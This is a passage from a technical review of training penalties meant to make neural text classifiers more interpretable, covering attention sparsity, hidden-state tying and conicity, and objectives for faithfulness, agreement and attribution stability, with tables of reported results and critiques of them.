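Part of such a gap may come from the highlights. If annotators mark a larger share of the words in posts about women, even random scores will have a higher AUPRC on those posts. Subtracting the AUPRC of random scores for each group, or using AUC instead, would remove this effect. This effect can't explain why the gap narrowed, because the highlights were the same for every model.

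Sampling error affects the SHAP results much more than the integrated gradients results. Talukdar and colleagues computed SHAP for only 1,400 entries, about 175 per group. Their effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between entries, so each group's average has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if the groups were equal, the best and worst of the eight averages would typically differ by about 0.06, and SHAP's gaps were 0.02 to 0.07. SHAP's differences between groups weren't statistically significant for any model, including ordinary BERT. Integrated gradients covered 26,721 entries, so sampling error is a much less likely reason for the fall from 0.058 to 0.030, though a different seed might have given a different result.

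Talukdar and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and a narrower gap in plausibility isn't always an improvement. Suppose a classifier flags posts about refugees because of the word "refugees", while annotators highlight the insult next to it. A faithful attribution should match the highlights poorly, and the low score would give a moderator good reason to distrust the classifier. Deleting the top-ranked words separately for each group would help show whether the adversarial loss reduced the classifier's reliance on words like "refugees" or only made the explanations look more alike.

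## Penalties on attention sparsity and on hidden states

Human highlights are costly to collect and annotators often disagree about them, so researchers have also tried penalties that don't need them. Some control how concentrated the attention weights are, while others keep the hidden states of a text distinct. Concentrated attention doesn't reliably show which input words matter, though it looks easier to interpret. Penalties on hidden states have made several attribution methods agree more, perhaps because the penalties make the classifier simpler. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from LSTMs and small transformers.

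### Concentrating attention on a few words

People usually highlight a few words, whereas a BiLSTM often spreads its attention over the whole text. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tested whether concentrating the attention brings it closer to the highlights. They added the entropy of the attention weights to the classification loss, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.1:

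$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\log_T\alpha_t$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 1 if they are all equal and 0 if one token gets all the attention.

They compared this penalty with supervision from human highlights and with a heuristic target that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. The heuristic still relies partly on highlights, because on single texts it weights each word by how often annotators highlighted it. The data were HateXplain, restaurant reviews from Yelp and the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

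Human highlights made attention more plausible on all three datasets but lowered accuracy on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to skip words that both sentences share. The heuristic worked well on the restaurant reviews but had little effect on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The entropy penalty produced only small gains, and none on the restaurant reviews in a second comparison.

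The penalty also did damage when $\lambda$ was too large. One e-SNLI pair describes two children on a rug with some wooden bricks. At $\lambda=0.06$, the attention concentrated on "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and the F-score on the dataset fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. The penalty is the same whether attention rests entirely on "with" or entirely on "children", because the entropy is zero in both cases.

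The number of BiLSTM layers affected how well attention matched the highlights more than any of the three training terms did. With three or five layers instead of one, the match was worse whichever term the researchers used. They suggest that additional layers keep information useful for predicting the label and discard information that distinguishes one token from another. They measured only how well attention matched the highlights, so it is unknown whether any of the classifiers relied more on the highlighted words.

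### Sparse attention over mixed hidden states

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention indicates which inputs are important. Instead of adding a penalty, they replaced the softmax, which always gives every token some weight, with a function called sparsemax:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p-z\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ contains the attention scores before normalisation, and $p$ can be any set of non-negative weights that sum to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0.

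They trained BiLSTMs and two-layer transformers, then used gradients to measure the importance of each input word and each hidden state. The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these measures and the attention weights.

| Model and data | Input words: softmax | Input words: sparsemax | Hidden states: softmax | Hidden states: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
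| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In the BiLSTMs, sparse attention and gradients ranked the hidden states almost identically. Much of this agreement is automatic, because a hidden state with zero attention has no effect on the output, so its gradient is also zero. For the input words, sparsemax lowered the correlation between attention and gradients in four of the six cases. The only clear increase was for the BiLSTM on SST, and it disappeared when Meister and colleagues measured importance by deleting words (0.35 with softmax, 0.34 with sparsemax).

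Attention that rests entirely on one position can still draw on the whole sentence, because hidden states already mix words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influence a single hidden state, on a scale where 1 means all words have equal influence. For the BiLSTM on SST, the average was 0.93 with softmax and 0.91 with sparsemax.

They also write that importance spreads over more input words as attention becomes sparser, but their own correlations contradict this. They report correlations from −0.41 to −0.94 between the sparsity setting and the entropy of input importance, which would mean that importance becomes more concentrated. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong. However, they found high entropy at every setting, so sparse attention did not reduce the important inputs to a few words.

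### Spreading attention out

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, used the opposite penalty for a different purpose. Hate speech classifiers may flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree" because it names two groups. To make BERT consider more of the context, they rewarded high attention entropy in every layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}-\beta\sum_{l=1}^{12}H^l$$

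$H^l$ is the entropy of each token's attention in layer $l$, averaged over tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues' penalty applies to the weights that select from finished hidden states, whereas this one applies to the weights that build those states, so both could be useful in the same model.

Attanasio and colleagues measured bias on template sentences such as "I love all" and "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. The AUC for telling hateful from harmless sentences that name the same group rose from 71.0 to 80.1 per cent after training on English misogyny data, and from 69.4 to 74.3 on a general hate speech dataset. On Italian misogyny data it rose from 47.3 to 48.6, still no better than guessing.

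The gains in accuracy are less convincing. On the general dataset, the weighted F1 score rose from 64.7 to 83.1 per cent, but 88 per cent of the test posts are hateful, and a classifier that labels every post hateful would score 82.8. On the templates, where half the sentences are hateful, weighted F1 fell from 50.2 to 40.1. The penalty seems to have made the classifier label more texts hateful. AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold, so this shift doesn't explain the improvement in bias.

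Attanasio and colleagues also list the words with the narrowest attention in ordinary classifiers as likely sources of bias. For English misogyny detection, these include "girls", "stupid" and "shut". Narrow attention shows that a word's vector takes in little context, but it doesn't show how much the classifier uses that vector to choose a label.

They tested no attribution methods. Wider attention in every layer mixes more words into each hidden state, so it could make attention weights even less informative about individual words. A penalty that reduces bias may therefore make a classifier harder to explain.

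### The output as a weighted sum over positions

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, show why mixed hidden states make attention uninformative. In a BiLSTM with one attention layer, the output before conversion to a probability (the logit) is

$$z=\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t+b=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t+b)=\sum_t\alpha_t z_t$$

The constant $b$ can move inside the sum because the attention weights add up to one. Each $z_t$ is the logit the model would produce if position $t$ got all the attention. The prediction is therefore an average of per-token logits, weighted by attention.

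In the following example with invented numbers, the mixed hidden states all contain the sentiment of the whole review, while each distinct hidden state mainly represents its own word.

| | "slow" | "but" | "superb" | "ending" | Output logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Per-token logits, mixed states | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| Per-token logits, distinct states | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.20 |

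With mixed states, swapping the attention weights on "slow" and "superb" changes the output from 2.04 to 1.89, so the probability of "positive" falls only from 0.88 to 0.87. With distinct states, the same swap lowers the output from 2.2 to −0.8 and changes the label. This explains how Jain and Wallace could rearrange attention weights with so little effect.

Even with distinct hidden states, attention weights only partly explain a prediction, because each token's contribution also depends on its logit. "Ending" gets twice as much attention as "slow" but contributes nothing, since its logit is zero. "Slow" contributes −0.2, but its attention weight doesn't show that it counts against the label. The product $\alpha_t z_t$ would be a better score than $\alpha_t$ alone.

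### Conicity and tying

Two penalties try to make the hidden states more distinct. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, penalise conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h),\qquad \bar h=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}h_j$$

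Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. If they have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, it is $1/\sqrt T$, or about 0.23 for a 19-token sentence and 0.07 for a 179-token review. Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity of 0.68 on SST and 0.69 on IMDb. The penalty reduced it to 0.20 and 0.08, about the same as for vectors in random directions. Accuracy fell from 81.8 to 80.0 per cent on SST and from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent on IMDb.

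Low conicity means that the hidden states differ, but not that each one represents its own word. If the states at "slow" and "superb" exchanged their contents, conicity would stay the same, and attention would point to the wrong word. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty, called tying, rules this out by keeping each hidden state close to the embedding of its word:

$$\mathrm{tying}(H,E)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert_2^2$$

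In tests on BiLSTMs, researchers randomly rearranged the attention weights after training. They also converted each per-token logit to a probability and averaged the probabilities. An average close to 0.5 means that most positions would not support a confident prediction alone.

| Dataset | F1: plain | F1: tying | Drop after rearranging: plain | Drop: tying | Per-token probability: plain | Per-token probability: tying |
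|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.712 | 0.586 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.887 | 0.615 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on how attention was distributed, but lowered F1 by about one point. The effect varied when Tutek and Šnajder stacked more LSTM layers. On IMDb with three layers, the drop after rearranging the attention weights was 21.3 points with tying and 1.4 points without it. The drop with tying was about half as large as with one layer.

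They also tried adding each word's embedding directly to its hidden state. They estimated that on SST this preserved slightly more information about the word than tying did, but the average per-token probability remained high at 0.685. Adding the embedding left information about other words in the hidden state, and training apparently has to remove that information to make attention informative.

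A larger drop after rearranging attention shows that attention matters to the output, but not that it ranks the input words correctly. Mohankumar and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the Pearson correlation between attention and integrated gradients. With the conicity penalty, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on SST and from 0.40 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.38 to 0.26 on sentence pairs from the SNLI inference dataset. The share of attention on punctuation also fell on Yelp, from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent.

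### Agreement between attribution methods

Jukić and colleagues asked whether the same penalties also increase agreement among attribution methods that don't use attention weights as scores. They suspected that mixed hidden states make it hard for any method to trace a prediction to single words. They trained a BiLSTM with attention (1.7 million parameters) and DistilBERT (67 million) on IMDb, SST-2, SUBJ and TREC. The model decides whether a sentence about a film is subjective in SUBJ, and whether a question asks about a person or another kind of entity in TREC.

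They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, and their SHAP variants, Deep SHAP and Grad-SHAP. The table gives Pearson's r, averaged over all six pairs of methods and five training runs.

| Dataset | LSTM: plain | LSTM: conicity | LSTM: tying | DistilBERT: plain | DistilBERT: conicity | DistilBERT: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
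| TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying increased agreement in every case. Conicity had a large effect on the LSTM for SST-2 and TREC but lowered agreement on IMDb. It made no difference to DistilBERT on SST-2 and TREC.

DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP gave practically identical scores on the LSTM, which raises its averages. However, the increase isn't limited to closely related methods. On TREC, the four pairs that combine a DeepLIFT method with an integrated gradients method averaged 0.32 without a penalty. With tying, they must have averaged about 0.9 for the overall average to reach 0.93. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average for these four pairs rose from 0.20 to at least 0.4.

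Conicity's uneven results are probably due to differences in the penalty's weight. Jukić and colleagues chose the largest weight that kept validation F1 within 3 points of the plain model's. That weight was 0.1, the smallest they tried, for DistilBERT on SST-2 and TREC, and 0.3 for the LSTM on IMDb. These are the three cases in which agreement did not rise. In the other five, the weight was 1 or 5. A larger weight might therefore increase agreement in DistilBERT on SST-2 as well, but with a larger drop in F1 than the researchers allowed.

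Even under this rule, the tying penalty lowered the LSTM's test F1 from 0.89 to 0.86 on IMDb and from 0.92 to 0.89 on SUBJ. With tying, DistilBERT's F1 stayed within a point of the plain model's on three datasets and was two points higher on IMDb.

### Low agreement on easy texts

Jukić and colleagues also sorted the texts by how often the model labelled them correctly over five epochs of training. The model labelled easy texts correctly every time, ambiguous ones two or three times, and hard ones never. Without a penalty, the attribution methods agreed most on the ambiguous texts. On SST-2, Pearson's r was 0.24 for easy texts, 0.36 for ambiguous ones and 0.30 for hard ones. With tying, the values rose to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.55.

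They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes barely affect the model's representation of it, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure. In a review with both "superb" and "delightful", either word might be enough for a confident prediction, so methods can divide the credit differently without any of them being obviously wrong. In the plain models, a text's representation was indeed less sensitive to its input embeddings when the model was more confident (a correlation of −0.39). With tying, this relationship mostly disappeared.

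Tying also made DistilBERT less confident, which could have increased agreement between methods by making every text a little more ambiguous. This probably does not explain the whole increase, because on three of the four datasets, methods agreed more on easy texts with tying than on ambiguous texts without it.

### Does tying produce a bag of words?

Jukić and colleagues infer that unfaithful attention and disagreement between methods have the same cause, the mixing of words in hidden states. A less favourable explanation is that tying removes context from the model. If the penalty reached zero in the BiLSTM, every hidden state would equal its word's embedding and the output would be

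$$z=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot e_t+b)$$

This model is a weighted bag of words, which ignores word order. "Superb" would have the same per-token logit in "superb" and in "not superb". Other words could change its contribution only by reducing the attention on it. Attribution methods should agree well on such a model, because its output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs.

DistilBERT can't tie its hidden states perfectly to their embeddings if its label depends only on the classification token's final vector. That token has the same embedding in every text, so every text would get the same label. But tying could still keep the other tokens' hidden states almost free of context and leave only the classification token to collect information from them.

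Accuracy on film reviews can't settle the question, because it hardly depends on context. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained an attention model that processes each word separately. It scored 80.1 per cent on SST and 88.3 on IMDb, within 2 points of the ordinary LSTM and about the same as the LSTM with the conicity penalty. A classifier could therefore stop using context almost entirely and still score about the same on these datasets. The same may be true of TREC, where agreement in the LSTM rose most, since the word "who" often identifies a question about a person.

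There is evidence against the bag-of-words explanation, at least for the conicity penalty. In bAbI 1, a simple question-answering task, the model reads who went where and must say where one of the people is. The context-free model answered 42 per cent of the questions correctly, while the LSTM with the conicity penalty answered all of them. The correlation between attention and integrated gradients was 0.91 for the LSTM with the penalty and 0.33 for the ordinary LSTM. So a model can have distinct hidden states and use context, and still get similar scores from attention and integrated gradients.

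Nobody has published a comparable test for tying, which restricts context more directly. One could use the planted cue from Bastings and colleagues in which the order of two tokens determines the label. A bag-of-words model can't learn this cue. If a classifier with tying learned it, and several attribution methods ranked both tokens at the top, the methods' agreement could not come from a loss of context. Shuffling the words of ordinary reviews would be an easier check, since a classifier that ignores order would still give the same labels.

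If tying produces something close to a bag of words, the attributions may still be more faithful than before, because the classifier has become easier to explain. A developer who can give up some context might reasonably accept this trade-off. But the result wouldn't show which method had explained the original classifier correctly, and it wouldn't help with tasks where word order matters. Agreement could also rise because the methods share a weakness. All four compare the input with a reference, often an all-zero embedding, so they could all underrate a word if training had moved its embedding close to that reference.

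### Sparse attention in larger models

Sparse attention has more potential if it applies to every layer, because the lower layers then mix fewer words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tested this on two language models that predict the next token, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo (7 billion). They gave every attention connection a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the models to minimise the expected number of open gates:

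$$\min_\theta\ \sum_l\mathbb E\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}\le\tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original model's loss. This reverses the usual constrained training, which minimises the classification loss and limits the penalty.

GPT-2's prediction loss rose by only about 0.02 when it used just 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and OLMo's rose by about 0.04 when it used 0.44 per cent. A closed gate blocks information completely, whereas a small softmax weight still lets some through. If no chain of open gates leads from "slow" to the final position, "slow" can't affect the prediction there. With sparse attention over a BiLSTM, a word that gets no attention weight can still affect the prediction, because the hidden states of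 other words may carry information about it.

With 0.22 per cent of connections open, each position in the 64-token texts used for GPT-2 still has roughly 10 to 20 open connections across the model's 144 heads, so some mixing remains. An open gate shows that information can flow, but not how much the prediction depends on it.

Draye and colleagues measured interpretability by how many components they needed to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. On a task where GPT-2 has to copy a letter from earlier in the text, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Draye and colleagues advise against treating these small circuits as complete explanations. They didn't compare word scores from different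 attribution methods, so their results don't show whether the methods would agree more on the sparse models.

Work on the hidden states of larger models has had other aims. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) uses the spread of hidden representations as a training signal for language models, but leaves the effects on interpretability to future work. No published study appears to have repeated Jukić and colleagues' agreement experiments on models larger than DistilBERT. Draye and colleagues' sparse models would suit such a study because they keep nearly all of their predictive ability, so a loss of context would be unlikely to explain why attribution methods agreed more on them than on the originals, if they did.

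## Training for faithfulness, agreement and stability scores

Researchers have also trained models to score well on measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness, agreement between two attribution methods, or stability when the input changes slightly. These objectives need no human highlights. The scores usually improve, but a higher score is weaker evidence of a better explanation if the model was trained to raise it.

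### Learning how to combine attention weights

To get one score per token from a transformer's attention weights, researchers usually average all layers or take the last one. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) instead trains the model to combine them. Its module has trainable weights for each layer, each head, and each number in the query and key vectors from which a head computes its attention. Either softmax or sparsemax normalises the token scores to sum to one, and sparsemax can set some of them to exactly zero.

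They add one or more of four losses to the cross-entropy. Write $p$ for the probability of the predicted label and $r$ for the tokens with the highest scores. The losses for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are then equivalent to

$$\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x\setminus r)}\Big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{suff}}=\max\Big(0,\ 0.1-\log\frac{p(r)}{p(x)}\Big)$$

The first is zero once deleting the top tokens lowers the probability by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 0.95 to 0.35. The second is zero only if the top tokens alone give a probability about a tenth higher than the full text does. That is impossible if the model is already 95 per cent confident, so the loss then favours slightly lower confidence in the full text.

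The consistency loss compares every pair of texts in a training batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(a_i,a_j)}{\lVert H_i-H_j\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here $a_i$ contains the token scores of text $i$, $H_i$ is the average of its hidden states, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The loss penalises differences between the explanations of texts that the model represents similarly. It is also zero if every text has the same scores at the same positions, which is an unhelpful solution.

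The fourth loss concerns simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. The observer is a second model, the student, which learns to reproduce the first model's labels and attention scores. After each step of the student's training, the first model is adjusted so that the student would have learned more from it. The student doesn't see the explanations during testing.

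The table shows the results on IMDb for ELECTRA, an encoder similar to BERT. SMaT is an earlier method that learns only how much weight to give each attention head.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Simulatability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.115 | 0.130 | 0.312 | 0.916 |
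| Integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.319 | 0.831 |
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.131 | 0.338 | 0.828 |
| SMaT | 0.275 | 0.129 | 0.340 | 0.926 |
| IvRA, softmax | 0.323 | 0.132 | 0.378 | 0.928 |
| IvRA, sparsemax | 0.273 | 0.040 | 0.366 | 0.944 |

Each IvRA figure comes from a different model, trained only for that column's criterion. When Xie and colleagues combined several losses, the models generally did worse on each criterion than models trained for it alone. Accuracy on IMDb was 95.4 per cent without these losses. It fell by less than half a point with the sufficiency or simulatability loss, by 2.3 points with the comprehensiveness loss and by 7.8 points with the consistency loss.

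### When the training target is also the test

IvRA's comprehensiveness is more than twice that of integrated gradients, but its training loss optimizes almost exactly what the test measures. Choosing the top tokens is a yes-or-no step, which normally blocks gradients. Without a smooth approximation of that step, the loss can't directly change which tokens the explanation selects. It can then only change the model's probabilities, for example by making the model less confident whenever words are missing, much as Hsia and colleagues did on purpose.

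Their experiment also suggests testing whether deleting random words lowers the IvRA model's confidence nearly as much as deleting its top-ranked words. If it does, the model has mainly learned to react to missing words, regardless of which ones. Xie and colleagues did not include random scores in their comparison.

The IvRA paper also doesn't specify whether the other attribution methods explained the IvRA model or an ordinary ELECTRA. If they explained an ordinary ELECTRA, integrated gradients might score as well as IvRA's learned combination of attention weights when applied to the IvRA model, in which case the combination would have contributed nothing. Running all the methods on both models would settle this.

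The size of the gain is uncertain too. The lead over integrated gradients is about two standard errors. For Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, IvRA's reported comprehensiveness of 0.325 on IMDb is the best result from 16 combinations of learning rate and decay. The other 15 ranged from 0.205 to 0.320. The methods that need no training had no such settings to choose from, although even the worst IvRA result is above LIME's 0.179. There may also be a copying error, since attention averaged over all layers has the same comprehensiveness, to three decimals, for ELECTRA and Llama 2 on all three datasets.

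Plausibility is a more independent measure here because none of the losses used human highlights. On Movie Reviews, the AUC was 0.78 after training for simulatability, 0.72 for sufficiency, 0.62 for comprehensiveness and 0.53 for consistency. Attention averaged over all layers had an AUC of 0.68, so training for comprehensiveness didn't bring the explanations closer to human highlights than averaging did. The trained explanations could still be more faithful, but a planted cue would test that better than another deletion score.

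### Ignoring words with small gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, reward faithfulness less directly. At each training step, they rank the words by gradient and replace the lowest-ranked ones with the nearest higher-ranked word before them. "Slow start but a superb ending" might become "slow start start start superb ending". The model then learns to give the original text $x$ and the altered text $\tilde x$ similar outputs:

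$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

If the model succeeds, words with small gradients matter little. The researchers tested this on text with a BiLSTM and averaged the results over five runs. SmoothGrad, one of their attribution methods, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

| Data and attribution method | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | With the extra loss | Sufficiency: ordinary | With the extra loss |
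|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, gradient | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Movie Reviews, integrated gradients | 0.265 | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Movie Reviews, SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.256 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.420 | 0.387 |
| e-SNLI, integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.461 | 0.419 |
| e-SNLI, SmoothGrad | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.476 | 0.455 |

On a third dataset, the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, no score changed by more than 0.001.

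The loss trains almost directly for the better sufficiency on Movie Reviews, since the model learns to keep its prediction when low-ranked words are removed. The higher comprehensiveness is better evidence because training never removes the top-ranked words. But training with randomly chosen words replaced might also help a model handle shortened texts. Ismail and colleagues give only one set of scores for random words per dataset, so we can't tell whether those scores improved too. On e-SNLI, random words had a sufficiency of 0.366, which is better than any attribution method achieved with the extra loss.

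Ismail and colleagues argue that deletion tests can be unreliable unless researchers know what an uninformative input looks like. In images of handwritten digits, the black background is uninformative, but text has no obvious equivalent. They avoided this problem by using synthetic time series in which they knew which inputs carried the signal. After the extra training, all six attribution methods identified those inputs more precisely in a convolutional network, but five of the six did so less precisely in a transformer. The gains for the BiLSTM may therefore not carry over to BERT and similar classifiers.

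### Rewarding agreement between methods

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train a model so that two attribution methods agree on it. Their method, PEAR, minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(a,b)+(1-\mu)\,p(a,b)\big]$$

where $a$ contains the gradients and $b$ the integrated gradients, $p$ is Pearson's correlation, and $s$ is Spearman's, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. (Their printed formula has a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement.) Ranks have no useful gradient, so the researchers use a smooth approximation.

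They expected this loss to push the model towards a linear function, whose gradient at the input equals the average gradient along any path to the input.

Perfect agreement doesn't require a fully linear model, though, because correlation ignores scale. If $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is any increasing function, the gradient at every point is a positive multiple of $w$, and so is the average gradient. Their correlation is therefore 1 even if $g$ flattens out. The loss instead discourages models in which the relative importance of the features changes along the path, which happens when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the effect of "superb" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

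The experiments used tabular data with six or seven features and small networks with three hidden layers. On California Housing, with $\lambda=0.5$, the share of feature pairs that gradients and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau for these two methods rose from 0.12 to 0.58. The function the network computes must have changed, because LIME uses only the model's outputs on altered inputs.

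The next table shows accuracy in per cent, with $\mu=0.75$ for the networks trained to agree.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, a seemingly small drop in accuracy on California Housing halved the network's advantage over the linear model. When the researchers rewarded only Pearson's correlation on this dataset, accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent, below the linear model's.

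Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods now agreed on meaningless scores. They added as many random features as real ones and counted how often a random feature appeared among the top five. On Electricity, the rate for LIME fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent. Most of the other rates stayed similar or fell, but the rate for SHAP on California Housing rose from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that training for agreement doesn't corrupt the explanations, but the increase on California Housing makes this less certain.

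The networks became more linear as $\lambda$ increased. Contour plots of the logits became straighter, and a linear model fitted the logits with a smaller error. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, also reduced that error but hardly improved agreement, so Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone is not enough. This comparison is flawed because the error depends on the size of the logits. Halving every logit halves the error without making the function straighter, and weight decay tends to shrink logits. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would make the comparison fairer.

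It is unclear how well PEAR would work on text. A review has hundreds of tokens, each embedded as several hundred numbers, and a word's meaning depends on context much more than a house's features do. The tying penalty does increase agreement in text classifiers, but it too may do so by making them use less context.

### Smoother functions and steadier gradients

An attribution is stable if a small change to the input changes it only slightly. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient becomes approximately

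$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H\delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Gradients are therefore more stable if the function has less curvature. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that penalising this curvature explicitly made training about four times slower. They reduced it at no extra cost by training with a learning rate just below the level at which training fails.

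Their explanation starts with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, which tends to overshoot narrow valleys in the loss. With a learning rate $\eta$, it can settle only where the curvature with respect to the parameters is at most about $2/\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ leads to flatter minima.

Flatter minima in turn tend to mean a smoother function of the input, because a network multiplies its inputs by its parameters. For a single unit $f=\phi(w\cdot x)$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $\phi' x$ and the derivative with respect to $x$ is $\phi' w$, so

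$$\Big\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the output is less sensitive to the weights, it is also less sensitive to the input, unless the weights grow. For whole networks, the argument relies on a similar inequality and on approximations that hold near the end of training.

They tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs, by searching for the small change to each image that altered its attribution most. The table shows the resulting change in the attribution's direction, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

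| Model and attribution method | Ordinary learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Transformer, last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Transformer, attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Transformer without softmax, last-layer attention | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Transformer without softmax, attention rollout | 0.29 | 0.17 |

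Gradients became more stable in both architectures, and accuracy rose by 6 points in each. Attention did not become more stable in the ordinary transformer, and rollout became much less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. A high learning rate enlarges the query and key weights, which lets attention concentrate on a few positions. Concentrated attention can then jump from one position to another.

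They then replaced the softmax with unnormalised attention scores that use the GELU activation function. With this change, the high learning rate made last-layer attention and rollout more stable, but both remained less stable than in the softmax model with an ordinary learning rate. Similar activation functions did not produce this benefit. On STL-10, a dataset with less training data, the high learning rate made rollout less stable even without softmax, at 0.61 compared with 0.12.

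The stability of the ordinary softmax attention isn't a sign of quality either. Its average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so the model spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Such a map changes little when the image changes, but it also hardly distinguishes between parts of the image.

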